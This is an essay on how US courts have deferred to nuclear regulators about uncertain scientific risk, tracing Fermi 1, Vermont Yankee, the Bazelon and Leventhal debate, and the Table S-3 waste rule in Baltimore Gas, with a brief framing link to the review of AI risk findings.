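# Judicial Deference to Regulators on Uncertain Scientific Risk: The Nuclear Power Cases and AI

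## How reactor decisions reached the courts

Judicial deference is a court's practice of accepting a government agency's judgment, within limits, even where the judges might have decided differently. In the United States, much of the law on deference about scientific risk grew out of disputes over nuclear power. From the 1950s on, unions, states and environmental groups challenged reactor licences and rules on radioactive waste in court. They often disputed a prediction, such as that a new type of reactor would run safely or that buried waste would stay in place for thousands of years. Nobody could test these predictions before the judges ruled, so the judges had to decide how far to trust the agency that had made them. Judges reviewing official findings about AI risks would face much the same difficulty.

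### The agency, the standard and the hearing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. It took over that work in 1975 from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress had created in 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies. According to the NRC's own history, the act made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety.

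Before the Commission lets a reactor operate, it must find that the plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The phrase comes from section 182 of the 1954 Act, which does not define it or attach a number to it. The AEC's regulations instead referred to operation "without undue risk". The D.C. Circuit, the federal court of appeals in Washington, treated the two wordings as substantially equivalent in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers, AFL-CIO v. United States* (1960). Both allow some risk to remain, and Congress left the Commission to decide how much is acceptable.

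A company has traditionally needed a construction permit to build a plant and then an operating licence to run it, though the NRC can now combine the two. Outsiders can take part in these proceedings under section 189(a) of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, which requires the Commission to give a hearing to anyone who asks for one and "whose interest may be affected" by the outcome. The Commission must also hold a hearing on every reactor construction permit, even if nobody objects. Congress added that duty in 1957, according to the Code's amendment notes, as reprinted by CustomsMobile. The Commission can issue an operating licence without a hearing if nobody asks for one.

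To take part in a reactor licensing hearing, a challenger must put forward a "contention", meaning a specific issue in dispute. Living near the site is not enough by itself. The D.C. Circuit accepted in 1974 that the Atomic Energy Commission may require more than an affected interest, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *BPI v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1974).

In the 1970s, a residents' group that believed a reactor's emergency cooling would fail could raise its objection in the agency's licensing process, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). The company filed a safety analysis and an environmental report. The Commission's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, each reviewed them, and both evaluations went into the record. A three-member Atomic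 Safety and Licensing Board then held a public hearing, which in those years ran much like a trial, as the legal scholar Metzger explains in *The Story of Vermont Yankee* (2005). If the board rejected the group's contention about the cooling system, the group could appeal to an appeal board within the agency (since abolished), and then to the Commission itself if the commissioners chose to take the case.

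After the agency's final order, the group can seek review only in a federal court of appeals, according to a Justice Department brief. The judges review the record that the agency compiled, without hearing witnesses or holding a new trial. They may deny the group's petition, which leaves the licence in place. They may remand the decision to the agency for more work or a better explanation. They may also vacate it, which cancels the licence until the agency acts again. A remand without vacatur leaves the licence in force, so the reactor can keep running even if the group wins its case. The court cannot write the safety analysis or issue a licence itself.

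The NRC changed the early steps of this process in 2026. Its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure for compulsory hearings, and in June the NRC announced that it would hold them early in its review of an application instead of near the end. A further rule, published in the Federal Register on 3 November, sorts most contested cases into three tracks with strict deadlines. It also ends the requirement that the staff compile a hearing file, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. Hearings will now start soon after the board admits a contention, while the staff are still reviewing the application, and the NRC wants to finish most cases in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The safety standards are unchanged, but judges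 depend on the record, which may be less complete when a hearing takes place before the staff finish their review.

### Making rules and reviewing them

When the same issue keeps coming up, the Commission can settle it once by a general rule instead of deciding it separately for each reactor. Two parts of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs federal agencies generally, matter most when it does so.

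Section 553 requires fairly little of an agency making a rule. The agency publishes a notice of what it proposes, lets interested people send in written comments, considers them, and issues the rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. It may allow oral presentations but doesn't have to. So when the Commission moves an issue from licence hearings into a rulemaking, a reactor's opponents can no longer count on questioning the Commission's experts in person. The dispute in *Vermont Yankee* was over whether judges could restore that opportunity.

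Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act sets the standards for judicial review of agency decisions, and 42 U.S.C. §2239 applies them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's orders. Judges decide questions of law and must set aside an action that exceeds the agency's powers, skips a legally required procedure, or is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". In practice, judges apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test by checking whether the agency considered the relevant factors and connected the facts to its choice. After a formal hearing, they also ask whether "substantial evidence" supports the findings, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept them. The statutory language doesn't settle how closely judges should examine an agency's scientific predictions, and the Supreme Court called for special deference to such predictions in *Baltimore Gas and Electric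 v. NRDC* (1983).

### Environmental review and the waste

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) gave opponents a second way to challenge reactors. Until then the AEC had maintained that it had no power to consider any environmental harm except radiation. Metzger recounts that a federal court agreed in 1969, in a dispute over the hot water that a reactor would discharge into the Connecticut River. NEPA ended that position. It requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed environmental impact statement before taking a major action that significantly affects the environment, and the Commission's staff circulate a draft for comment before they finish it.

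NEPA leaves the decision to the agency, so officials who have studied and disclosed a serious harm may still go ahead. But the courts enforced the duty to study. When the AEC tried to keep environmental issues out of hearings it had announced before March 1971, the D.C. Circuit wrote in *Calvert Cliffs'* that the agency's reading "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC did not appeal, and had to examine the environmental effects of plants already under construction.

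Those effects included waste. Fuel comes out of a reactor far more radioactive than it went in, because splitting uranium leaves unstable lighter atoms behind and because some of the uranium turns into plutonium. "High-level waste" means this spent fuel, or the residue left after a reprocessing plant has extracted the reusable uranium and plutonium. It becomes less dangerous only as its atoms decay, which each kind does at its own rate. Caesium-137 and strontium-90 lose half their radioactivity in about 30 years, so after 600 years, or twenty halvings, roughly a millionth remains. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half. Metzger says the various elements stay toxic for between 600 and millions of years. A burial site therefore has to be geologically stable enough to hold the material for longer than any human institution has lasted, and no regulator can test a site for that long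 before licensing it.

### The first case: Fermi 1

The first contested reactor licence to reach the Supreme Court predated NEPA and the licensing boards. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, formed by 14 utilities and 7 equipment makers, applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The plant, later known as Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, designed to use fast neutrons to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium and so make about 1.2 times as much fuel as it used. The AEC's own expert committee was "at best noncommittal" about the plant's safety, according to the Court's decision in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The AEC still granted a provisional construction permit that August, without a hearing, as the law then allowed. Three labour unions intervened to oppose it. After seven months of hearings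 in 1957 and two rounds of written decisions, the AEC confirmed the permit in May 1959.

That one decision contained four kinds of question, and much of the later argument about deference is over which of them belong to judges.

- What does the statute mean? The AEC read the Act as letting it put off a definitive safety finding until the plant was complete.
- What happened? Part of the core of EBR-I, a small experimental breeder in Idaho, had melted in 1955, and engineers needed to establish why.
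- What will happen? The AEC predicted that research already under way would show, before the completion date, whether the reactor could run without a credible chance of a large radioactive release.
- How much risk is acceptable? Two million people lived within 30 miles of the site. An AEC study of 1957 put the chance of a major reactor accident as exceedingly small, but estimated that a bad one could kill people 15 miles away. No measurement can settle whether that combination is "undue".

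The unions argued that the Act required the AEC to have the same assurance of safety before construction as before operation. They also said that once the company had spent some $45 million, the AEC would grant the operating licence without proper regard for the public. The D.C. Circuit agreed in June 1960, by two votes to one. Judge Edgerton wrote that the AEC had in effect found only that future evidence would probably show the reactor to be safe, and that predictions about the course of science did not satisfy the Act. Because the possible harm was so enormous, he would resolve any doubt in favour of safety. He added that no reactor should stand so close to so many people without "compelling reasons". Judge Burger, in dissent, could not believe that commissioners under oath would approve a dangerous plant to rescue an investment. If they ever did, he reasoned, the courts could stop them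 then.

The Supreme Court reversed in June 1961 by seven votes to two (Los Angeles Times, *50 years after ‘we almost lost Detroit’*, 2016). Justice Brennan's opinion began with the AEC's regulation on novel reactors, which required different findings for a permit and a licence. For a permit, the AEC needed enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor of the "general type" could operate safely at the site. For a licence, it had to find that the final design would not endanger the public. Brennan thought this difference sensible because the technology was changing so fast that engineers might solve a problem during construction. He also gave weight to the AEC's practice. The AEC had issued nine permits for developmental reactors in this way and had repeatedly described the procedure to its congressional oversight committee, which had never suggested a change. Brennan found no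 requirement for "compelling reasons" in the statute.

Brennan answered the worry about sunk costs by saying that the AEC had no authority to consider them. "We cannot assume that the Commission will exceed its powers," he wrote. He added that the company was building at its own risk, and that the unions could have another hearing, and go back to court, before the plant ran.

The ruling concerned when a safety finding had to be made. The unions did not deny that substantial evidence supported the preliminary finding, so the justices did not have to weigh the science of breeder reactors. They trusted that the commissioners would turn down a finished plant if the evidence went against it.

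Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, did not share that trust. He called the AEC's approach "light-hearted" and read the Act as requiring the safety finding before construction "or not at all". Once millions have been spent on a building, he wrote, momentum favors the applicant, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

The AEC licensed the plant for high power in December 1965, as Douglas had forecast. It would also have done so if the commissioners had been honestly satisfied that the plant was safe, so we cannot tell from the outcome who was right about momentum. In October 1966, as operators were raising the power, a zirconium plate came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of liquid sodium that cooled the core. Two fuel assemblies began to melt. Radiation alarms went off, and the operators shut the reactor down. According to the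 NRC's *Fermi* page, there was no abnormal release to the environment.

*Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that the plate was part of a safety feature added late in the design, out of concern that molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. The designers added metal guides to spread the fuel out and zirconium liners to shield the guides from the heat, and two of the liners tore off. In June and August 1966, instruments had shown sodium leaving some fuel elements far too hot, but the staff suspected the instruments were wrong. This history supports both sides of the 1961 argument. A finding about the "general type" of reactor could hardly have covered a part added so late, which is a reason to insist, as Brennan did, on a second review of the final design. But the AEC did review the final design, and it licensed the plant with the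 liners in it. The company restarted the reactor without the guides after three years and nine months, and decided in November 1972 to close it permanently.

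## The case for courts demanding better procedures

The Fermi case did not require the justices to decide how judges should handle technical evidence they cannot understand. By the early 1970s the D.C. Circuit faced that problem constantly, because Congress had made it the main court for challenges to new environmental and health rules. Its judges took to the work "like flies to honey", according to the D.C. Bar. Many people had come to suspect regulators of serving the industries they regulated, and the AEC was especially open to that suspicion because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The judges agreed that agencies needed closer supervision but disagreed about how courts should provide it.

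### Bazelon and Leventhal

David Bazelon, the court's chief judge, thought judges were not competent to assess the science behind many of the new rules. In a 1973 case on car emissions, which Metzger quotes, he wrote that courts should instead ensure a decision-making process whose results "can be held up to the scrutiny of the scientific community and the public".

A judge who can't tell whether buried waste will leak can still check whether the official who says it won't has had to answer a geologist who says it might, with the agency's working papers open to both. This kind of challenge exposes an official who has no answer and strengthens the agency's decision if he has a good one. Judges know how to oversee it and can do so without forming a view of the risk, so their own feelings about nuclear power matter less. Bazelon developed the argument in a 1977 Cornell Law Review article, *Coping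 with Technology through the Legal Process*. He would leave the final choice to experts and elected officials, and have judges check that the agency had considered the relevant information and heard from the people affected. He also saw that a right to challenge evidence is worth little to people who can't pay for experts. In another reactor case, he noted that groups opposing a plant may lack the money to make their case, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC*.

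His colleague Harold Leventhal also wanted strict review, but not through court-imposed procedures. Judges who agreed with him said that a court has no authority to demand procedures that neither a statute nor the Constitution requires. They also feared that trial-type hearings would ruin the quick, informal rulemaking that Congress had designed. They concluded that judges must learn enough of the subject to check the agency's reasoning themselves. Leventhal coined the term "hard look" review for this approach.

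Bazelon and Leventhal argued the point in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, decided in March 1976. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued rules in 1973 that reduced the lead in petrol in stages. A first panel of judges ruled for the challengers, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) records, but the full court upheld the rules by five votes to four. Bazelon and Leventhal both joined Judge Wright's majority opinion, but each wrote separately about method. Bazelon called the review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable. He thought the first panel had shown the danger when it told the head of the EPA that he had misjudged medical data. Leventhal answered that it was "better no judicial review at all than a charade", and that although giving up review of the evidence was easier, judges had no right to do so while the law required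 them to review these decisions.

*Ethyl* supports Bazelon up to a point. Judges who had read the same record reached opposite conclusions, and a commentator in the Environmental Law Reporter took the close vote as a sign of how much trouble courts still had with predictions of harm. But the judges also disagreed about how much proof the Clean Air Act required, which cross-examination would not have settled. Judges using Bazelon's method would also still need to understand some of the science to decide whether an expert's answer was good enough or whether the agency must allow another round of questions.

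### The Vermont Yankee licence and the waste table

In December 1967 the AEC gave the Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corporation a permit to build a reactor at Vernon, Vermont. Only one environmental group had asked to take part in the hearing, but seven took part when the company applied for its operating licence. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a new national group of environmental lawyers, took a leading role. The opponents wanted the environmental statement to cover what happens to fuel after it leaves the reactor, including reprocessing and storage. The licensing board refused. In June 1972 the appeal board agreed, reasoning that nobody could know which reprocessing plant would take Vermont Yankee's fuel and that methods might change over the reactor's forty-year life.

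The same objection kept coming up in other licence cases, so in November 1972 the AEC proposed to settle it with a general rule. The rule would either leave reprocessing and disposal out of licence decisions or give each stage of the fuel's life a standard set of figures, which the staff would copy into the environmental statement for every new reactor. The staff had already drawn up these figures in what became known as Table S-3. They worked out the land, water and energy each stage would use, and the pollution it would cause, for the fuel a model reactor needs in a year. Liquid releases of uranium and its decay products, for instance, came to 2.4 curies (a unit of radioactivity), of which 2 came from milling the ore. The only effect listed for waste disposal was the land a storage site would permanently occupy. The table had no entry for radioactive releases from buried waste because the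 staff assumed there would be none (the zero-release assumption).

The AEC held a two-day hearing on the proposal in February 1973, which was more than section 553 required. A three-member board, two of them scientists who knew the subject, could question the speakers. The AEC published its background documents beforehand and accepted written comments for 30 days afterwards. But it did not let participants cross-examine witnesses, demand internal documents, or suggest questions for the board to ask.

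The AEC was reluctant to allow cross-examination because it had recently done so in a rulemaking on emergency cooling systems, and the hearings took more than 100 days. But the opponents' lawyer, Anthony Roisman, concluded from the same hearings that only cross-examination and access to documents would bring out the doubts of lower-ranking staff, which senior officials had left out of their testimony.

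The evidence for the zero-release assumption came mainly from Frank Pittman, who ran the AEC's waste management and transportation division. The staff's published survey had not discussed how to dispose of high-level waste, so Pittman explained the plan at the hearing. The AEC would keep the waste in a surface building until it had developed a permanent site in beds of salt. Pittman showed drawings of the building but said little about how operators would prevent or repair a failure of its cooling system. He said the water would take more than a week to boil away, which would give them time to take corrective action, and he called a meltdown there "incredible". He gave few details about the permanent site, but rated the chance of developing an acceptable one in salt as "very high". He considered worry about waste a "bugaboo" and no reason to delay "an essential technology".

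The board asked Pittman questions about the surface building but did not press him on the permanent site. Roisman spoke next. Pittman had described a programme of "perpetual management", and Roisman said the public deserved the right to ask, "What does that mean?" He and Henry Kendall of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology brought up the AEC's earlier troubles with waste. The year before, the AEC had admitted that its chosen site in the salt beds of Lyons, Kansas, was unsuitable. Abandoned oil and gas holes ran through the area, and a nearby mine was using large amounts of water to remove salt, so water might have reached the waste and carried it out.

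In April 1974 the AEC adopted the table. It said the hearing had produced "considerable information" about waste storage, and that the opponents had never hinted at what they would have shown by cross-examination. It did not apply the table to Vermont Yankee's own licence because it considered the effects "relatively insignificant".

### The two decisions of July 1976

Bazelon wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976). He described Pittman's remarks as "vague, but glowing", and held that the agency could not have reached a reasoned decision without examining its past mistakes and admitting where experts disagreed. He listed ways the agency could have created a "genuine dialogue", from informal meetings between staff and opponents to limited cross-examination and money for the opponents' own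 research. He said that he was not ordering the agency to use any of them, but that it had to produce "in one way or another" a record that fully developed the facts. The court threw out the parts of the rule that dealt with waste and reprocessing and sent Vermont Yankee's licence back to the agency, by then the NRC.

Judge Tamm, in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, agreed only with the result. He too found the record inadequate, but criticised the majority for demanding more procedure. Bazelon then oddly added a separate statement to his own majority opinion, urging agencies to try new kinds of hearing. His majority opinion also wrongly said that the hearing board had not questioned Pittman at all. When the NRC pointed out the mistake, the court deleted those words and changed nothing else. The mistake weakens the court's claim to have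 read the record carefully, though the board's few questions had hardly touched on the permanent site.

The NRC stopped issuing reactor licences until it could revise its survey and propose an interim rule.

The court decided *Aeschliman v. NRC* the same day, again with an opinion by Bazelon. The case concerned two reactors that Consumers Power wanted to build at Midland, Michigan, partly to sell steam to a Dow Chemical works across the river. A local group had submitted 119 environmental objections, and in 17 of them it argued in various ways that saving energy could make the plant unnecessary. The group stayed away from the 1972 hearings on those objections. Its lawyer, Myron Cherry, said they clashed with the hearings on emergency cooling. He was also known for dragging out licence cases to cost the builders money.

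Bazelon's court sent the permits back because the environmental statement had not examined energy conservation, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Aeschliman v. NRC* (1976). The licensing board had said it was not its place to ask whether people's customary uses of electricity were "proper", and the Commission had added that opponents must offer some evidence before it would look into conservation. The court held that the agency had to investigate a plausible alternative once opponents had drawn attention to it. Bazelon also objected to a safety report in which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards mentioned "other problems" with large reactors without explaining them. He thought the board should have asked the committee for an explanation that a layman could follow.

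### What the Supreme Court held

Bazelon had asked whether the AEC's procedures were enough "to ventilate the issues". In November 1977, Vermont Yankee's lawyer, Thomas Dignan, complained to the U.S. Supreme Court that no agency could obey such a test. "I don't know how to construct this ventilator," he said, according to the transcript of *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corporation v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1977).

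The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1978), reversing both decisions by seven votes to none, with two justices not taking part. Justice Rehnquist wrote that section 553 sets, "generally speaking", the most procedure that courts may demand when an agency makes a rule, though the agency may choose to offer more.

Rehnquist relied first on what Congress had meant when it passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946. The NRDC argued that the Act set only minimum procedures, and it could point to a Senate report saying that matters "of great import" should get more elaborate ones. Rehnquist read the same report as leaving that choice to the agency. His reading is more natural, since the passage describes what agencies "might" do and never mentions courts.

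Rehnquist then argued that if judges decided afterwards whether an agency had picked the best procedures, agencies could not know in advance what would satisfy them. To protect themselves, they would hold something close to a trial every time, and informal rulemaking would lose its advantages. He called the Bazelon court's review "Monday morning quarterbacking" because it judged the AEC's choice of procedures by the record the hearing produced instead of by what the AEC knew when it planned the hearing. He also denied that more procedure necessarily makes a better record, since an agency making a rule can rely on studies and written comments without holding a hearing.

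Finally, he wrote that Congress had chosen "to at least try nuclear energy", and that federal judges could not reopen that choice while claiming only to review an agency. "Time may prove wrong the decision to develop nuclear energy," he added, but Congress or the states would have to make that judgment. This reason is his weakest as applied to the waste rule, because Congress had also passed NEPA, and a court that tells an agency to explain its plans for waste has not decided against reactors.

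It carries more weight in the Midland case, where Rehnquist was much angrier. He wrote that undoing years of review because one report mentioned other problems "borders on the Kafkaesque". He held that judges must assess the board's treatment of energy conservation by what it knew at the time, and that few officials had taken conservation seriously before the oil shortages of 1973. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) disputed that history. It cited the opponents' claim, in their brief, that AEC witnesses had told Congress of their duty to consider conservation about two years before the staff prepared the Midland statement. Judge Fahy, who had sat on the Midland panel, protested to his colleagues that the justices had also overlooked the fact that the court of appeals had never stopped construction. In 1984 Consumers Power abandoned the unfinished plant, which had begun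 to sink into the ground. It had spent $4.2 billion on a project that it first priced at $359 million.

The ruling has limits. Rehnquist allowed that the Constitution might require more procedure when a rule singles out a few people on individual grounds. He left open whether judges could step in if an agency abandoned a long-settled practice without justification, and he kept an exception for "extremely compelling circumstances". More important for the waste table, he sent the question of whether Pittman's testimony was good enough back to the D.C. Circuit, which was "entirely free" to strike down the rule again for lack of support.

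### Did the lower court order new procedures?

The Supreme Court's criticism is fair only if Bazelon's court had ordered procedures, and people who read his opinion closely disagreed about whether it had. When the case first reached the justices, the government filed a brief that presented two readings. The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, thought the court of appeals had only found the record inadequate, while the NRC thought it had demanded more procedure. Dignan, who needed the procedural reading to win, conceded at oral argument that the opinion "admits of different readings by different people".

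Justice Brennan tried to spare his friend Bazelon a reversal. He drafted an opinion dismissing the case, arguing that the D.C. Circuit had objected only to the record and that the NRC was already replacing the rule. Rehnquist and three other justices voted against dismissal, and Brennan eventually joined Rehnquist's opinion.

Bazelon's opinion does give Rehnquist's reading considerable support. Bazelon framed the question as one about procedures, and after finding the testimony inadequate he discussed possible procedures at length. The NRDC's behaviour also counts against the milder reading. It told the justices that the case was only about the record, but soon after winning in 1976 it had sent the NRC more than 13 pages of procedures, including cross-examination, that it said the ruling required.

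Bazelon, however, refused to dictate any particular procedural device and remarked that the original procedures might do if the agency ran them in "a more sensitive, deliberate manner". The Environmental Law Reporter argued that Rehnquist had ignored the difference between ordering a procedure and checking whether the whole record showed real chances to take part. Metzger calls Bazelon's opinion "a masterpiece of obfuscation" on this point, but finds it hard to read as anything other than a demand for more public participation.

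Her reading seems right. Bazelon didn't prescribe a method, but he thought the record was thin because nobody had been able to question Pittman closely, and he expected the NRC to change that. The NRC planned new hearings at which participants could propose questions for the board, while insisting that its old procedures had been adequate for most issues. It was adding procedures it considered unnecessary because it couldn't tell what the judges wanted, as Rehnquist predicted agencies would.

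It is less clear that cross-examination would have improved the waste rule. Roisman and Kendall had already raised the AEC's past failures at the hearing. The AEC gave them no serious answer, and a court could object to that, as Tamm did, without asking for any new procedure. Bazelon's case is stronger for doubts that staff members keep to themselves, because outsiders can't comment on a memo they have never seen.

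### What remains of Bazelon's view

Bazelon's defenders reply that the justices were wrong to stop courts from demanding better procedures. The Environmental Law Reporter argued in 1978 that as environmental questions become more technical, judges become less able to review the substance, so it matters more that somebody else has tested the evidence in open debate. Metzger adds that the ruling pushed judges towards close review of technical records, which they are often poorly equipped to do. It may also have made them less candid. A judge who thinks an agency should have let outsiders question its expert now has to criticise the evidence instead, and the agency may not learn the court's real objection.

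She also thinks Rehnquist exaggerated the danger. Not even the D.C. Circuit wanted full trials for every rule, and courts and agencies might in time have agreed on when extra steps were worthwhile. Close review of the substance also causes much the same problem that he feared from procedural review. An agency that expects judges to search its record for gaps will answer every objection at length, and its rules will take years. This is a fair criticism of the Court's reasoning about delay, but it does not provide the legal authority that Leventhal said was missing.

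Leventhal regarded *Vermont Yankee* as a victory for his side because the justices had left substantive review in place. The waste table soon returned to the Court for review of its substance in *Baltimore Gas*. Bazelon's ideas also survived in part, because judges kept reading the brief text of section 553 generously. They still required agencies to disclose the studies behind a proposed rule, and to give notice again if the final rule differed too much from the proposal. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Supreme Court explained how this could be consistent with *Vermont Yankee*. Judges may insist on an explanation full enough to evaluate, but may not impose specific procedures that have no basis in the Act.

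The Court has since enforced that limit. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), it struck down a D.C. Circuit doctrine that made agencies invite public comment before changing certain interpretations of their own regulations. The Act exempts such interpretations from notice and comment, and the Court quoted *Vermont Yankee* on the maximum procedures that courts may require of agencies. It relied on the case again in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), in refusing to let judges ask whether an agency had kept an "open mind" about comments it received after issuing an interim rule.

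## The case for deferring most at the frontiers of science

*Vermont Yankee* stopped judges from demanding extra hearings, but it left the D.C. Circuit free to decide whether the evidence supported Table S-3. The D.C. Circuit struck the table down again in 1982, and the Supreme Court reversed again in 1983. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, Justice O'Connor (1983) wrote for the Court that judges must generally be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". Lawyers now cite that passage for the general view that the harder a prediction is to check, the more a court should trust the experts who made it, although the case was about something narrower.

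### How the table worked

Table S-3, which the D.C. Circuit reprinted in its 1982 opinion, has three columns. The first lists environmental effects, the second gives the yearly amount of each for the model reactor, and the third puts that amount in proportion or explains where it goes. For example, producing the fuel and handling the waste take 323,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, which the third column gives as 5 percent of what the reactor produces.

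The licensing board weighed these amounts along with the plant's other costs and benefits. At first, boards thought the rule barred them from discussing the health effects of those amounts. The Commission allowed that discussion in April 1978, and in the final version of July 1979 it told boards to consider social and cumulative effects as well. But boards still had to accept the table's assumptions about buried waste.

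When the Commission revised the table, it added a figure for high-level waste (HLW) in a line labeled "TRU and HLW (deep)". TRU is transuranic waste, which contains elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium. The second column gives 1.1 × 10⁷ (11 million) curies. The third column, where the effect of this radioactivity would normally appear, has only the words "Buried at Federal Repository". The staff explained in the supporting documents that the waste would stay wholly inside the repository after sealing. The board applied this zero-release assumption to the 11 million curies and counted their environmental effect as zero.

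One curie is 37 billion atomic decays a second. Eleven million curies is about 26 times the combined radioactivity of the gases for which the table gives figures, and nearly a thousand times that of the low-level solid waste. If a millionth of that waste's eleven million curies escaped, the release would be 11 curies, almost half the table's entry for carbon-14. These comparisons show how much depended on the assumption that none of the waste would escape, though they are rough, because some substances do far more harm per curie than others and the waste would lose much of its radioactivity before a leak was likely.

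The staff based this choice on a study of burial in a bed of salt several hundred metres down, which they considered the most likely method. They estimated how often something might break the site open, and O'Connor gives some of their figures in a footnote. A meteor large enough to damage the repository would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years. A geological fault would cut through the Delaware Basin in New Mexico, one possible location, once in 25 billion years. Even a 50-megaton bomb exploding on the surface would not breach the site. The staff also traced how contaminated water might flow out of a failed repository, and found the consequences insignificant. They admitted that nobody could rigorously verify such estimates, and they had to assume that the government would find a suitable site.

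In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission called the evidence that it would find a suitable site for a nuclear waste repository "tentative but favorable". It acknowledged uncertainty about both the site and how well the repository would perform. It still kept its assumption of zero release from the repository, because it believed the probabilities favoured that assumption and saw "no advantage" in having licensing boards repeatedly weigh the same uncertainty.

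### Bazelon's second attempt

On 27 April 1982 the D.C. Circuit threw out all three versions of the rule by two votes to one. Bazelon wrote the opinion, and Judge Edwards, visiting from another court of appeals, joined him on the waste issue. Bazelon objected that the Commission had admitted a risk and then arranged its rules so that the risk could never affect a decision to license a reactor. He did not repeat his earlier complaint about the hearings.

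He considered two readings of the zero. If it was a finding of fact, he thought it was plainly wrong. An agency may leave a harm out of an environmental statement when there is no significant risk of it, but not merely because it is unlikely. Otherwise any agency facing an uncertain danger could avoid discussing it by predicting that it would not happen. Government geologists had testified to the technical uncertainties, a review group reporting to the President had written that zero release "cannot be assured", and the Commission itself had conceded the point.

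He thought it fairer to treat the zero as a way for the Commission to decide the waste question itself. He did not object to settling a common question once for all reactors. The Commission could even have weighed the risk from waste against some benefit that every reactor shares, and told boards to ignore both. But it had neither found the risk insignificant nor named anything that outweighed it. Every licence decision therefore ignored the danger that the sealed repository might leak, and the danger that the government might never build one, leaving the waste in some other store, possibly at the reactor.

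Bazelon's treatment of the gases shows more clearly what he would have accepted. The staff had made worst-case assumptions about them, for instance that all the krypton-85 in the spent fuel would escape during reprocessing. He upheld these entries because a board that approves a plant on worst-case figures has taken the risk fully into account. The Commission could have used a similarly cautious figure for buried waste, or told every board to consider the uncertainty in the same standard way. When the Commission asked for a rehearing and complained that he wanted it to turn uncertainty into numbers, he replied that he had "said nothing about quantification".

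Bazelon's demand was therefore more modest than it sounds, but a board could probably have done little with a standard warning. Every reactor adds the same kind of waste to the same repository, so the warning would matter only for a plant whose benefits barely exceeded its costs. As Bazelon pointed out, the Commission accepted that the uncertainty was relevant in close cases.

Judge Wilkey, dissenting from Bazelon's opinion, accused the majority of taking "too hard a look" and of bringing back reasoning that the Supreme Court had rejected in 1978. He argued that uncertainty is not a separate environmental cost, because every estimate contains some and NEPA does not require agencies to list it separately. In his view, the zero was a practical figure for a limited purpose, and the Commission had openly said what it did not know.

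Wilkey also proposed a test for how closely judges should examine an agency's predictions. Under his test, judges should examine a prediction as they would a fact if the agency presents it as fact and hides its assumptions, but give it the greater deference they give policy choices if the agency presents it as a judgment and discloses its assumptions. This is one of the better ideas in the litigation because it gives agencies that want deference a reason to be frank.

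Wilkey also pointed out that Bazelon was inconsistent. New York State had challenged the Commission's forecast that the industry and the government could afford the planned disposal facilities. Bazelon upheld that forecast although he found the reasoning behind it "far from transparent". Wilkey asked why Bazelon should be less patient with a technical forecast than with an economic one.

Wilkey was less convincing on the size of the risk. The NRDC's lawyer had said that people drilling at random might cause a leak once every 2,500 years. Wilkey found this less worrying than the lawyer's own chance of dying on a given day from influenza or a volcanic eruption. But at that rate, a repository with an expected life of 250,000 years would leak about a hundred times, and one person's risk on one day tells us little about the total harm.

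### O'Connor's reasons

By 17 June, opponents of the Seabrook reactors in New Hampshire had already raised Bazelon's ruling before the reactors' licensing board, according to a letter in the NRC's files. Wilkey did not ask the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case because he did not want to delay Supreme Court review. On 6 June 1983 the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to none, with Justice Powell taking no part. McChesney (1983) noted in *Vermont Yankee Revisited* that it was the Court's third ruling on nuclear energy that term.

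O'Connor agreed with Bazelon more than the result suggests. She accepted that, in general, an agency must consider all significant environmental risks in its decision. But she thought the Commission could do this by deciding once, for every reactor, that the uncertainty about waste was too small to affect any licensing decision. Judges then had to ask only whether that general decision was arbitrary.

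Bazelon had denied that the Commission ever made such a decision. The closest its 1979 statement comes to one is the conclusion that counting leaks from a sealed repository as zero did not make the table as a whole significantly less cautious. O'Connor drew some support from Commissioner Gilinsky, who had found it "virtually inconceivable" that the table should affect whether a plant got its licence. But the agency's appeal board, while rechecking licences in 1977, strongly implied that its reading of the waste entry could change some outcomes.

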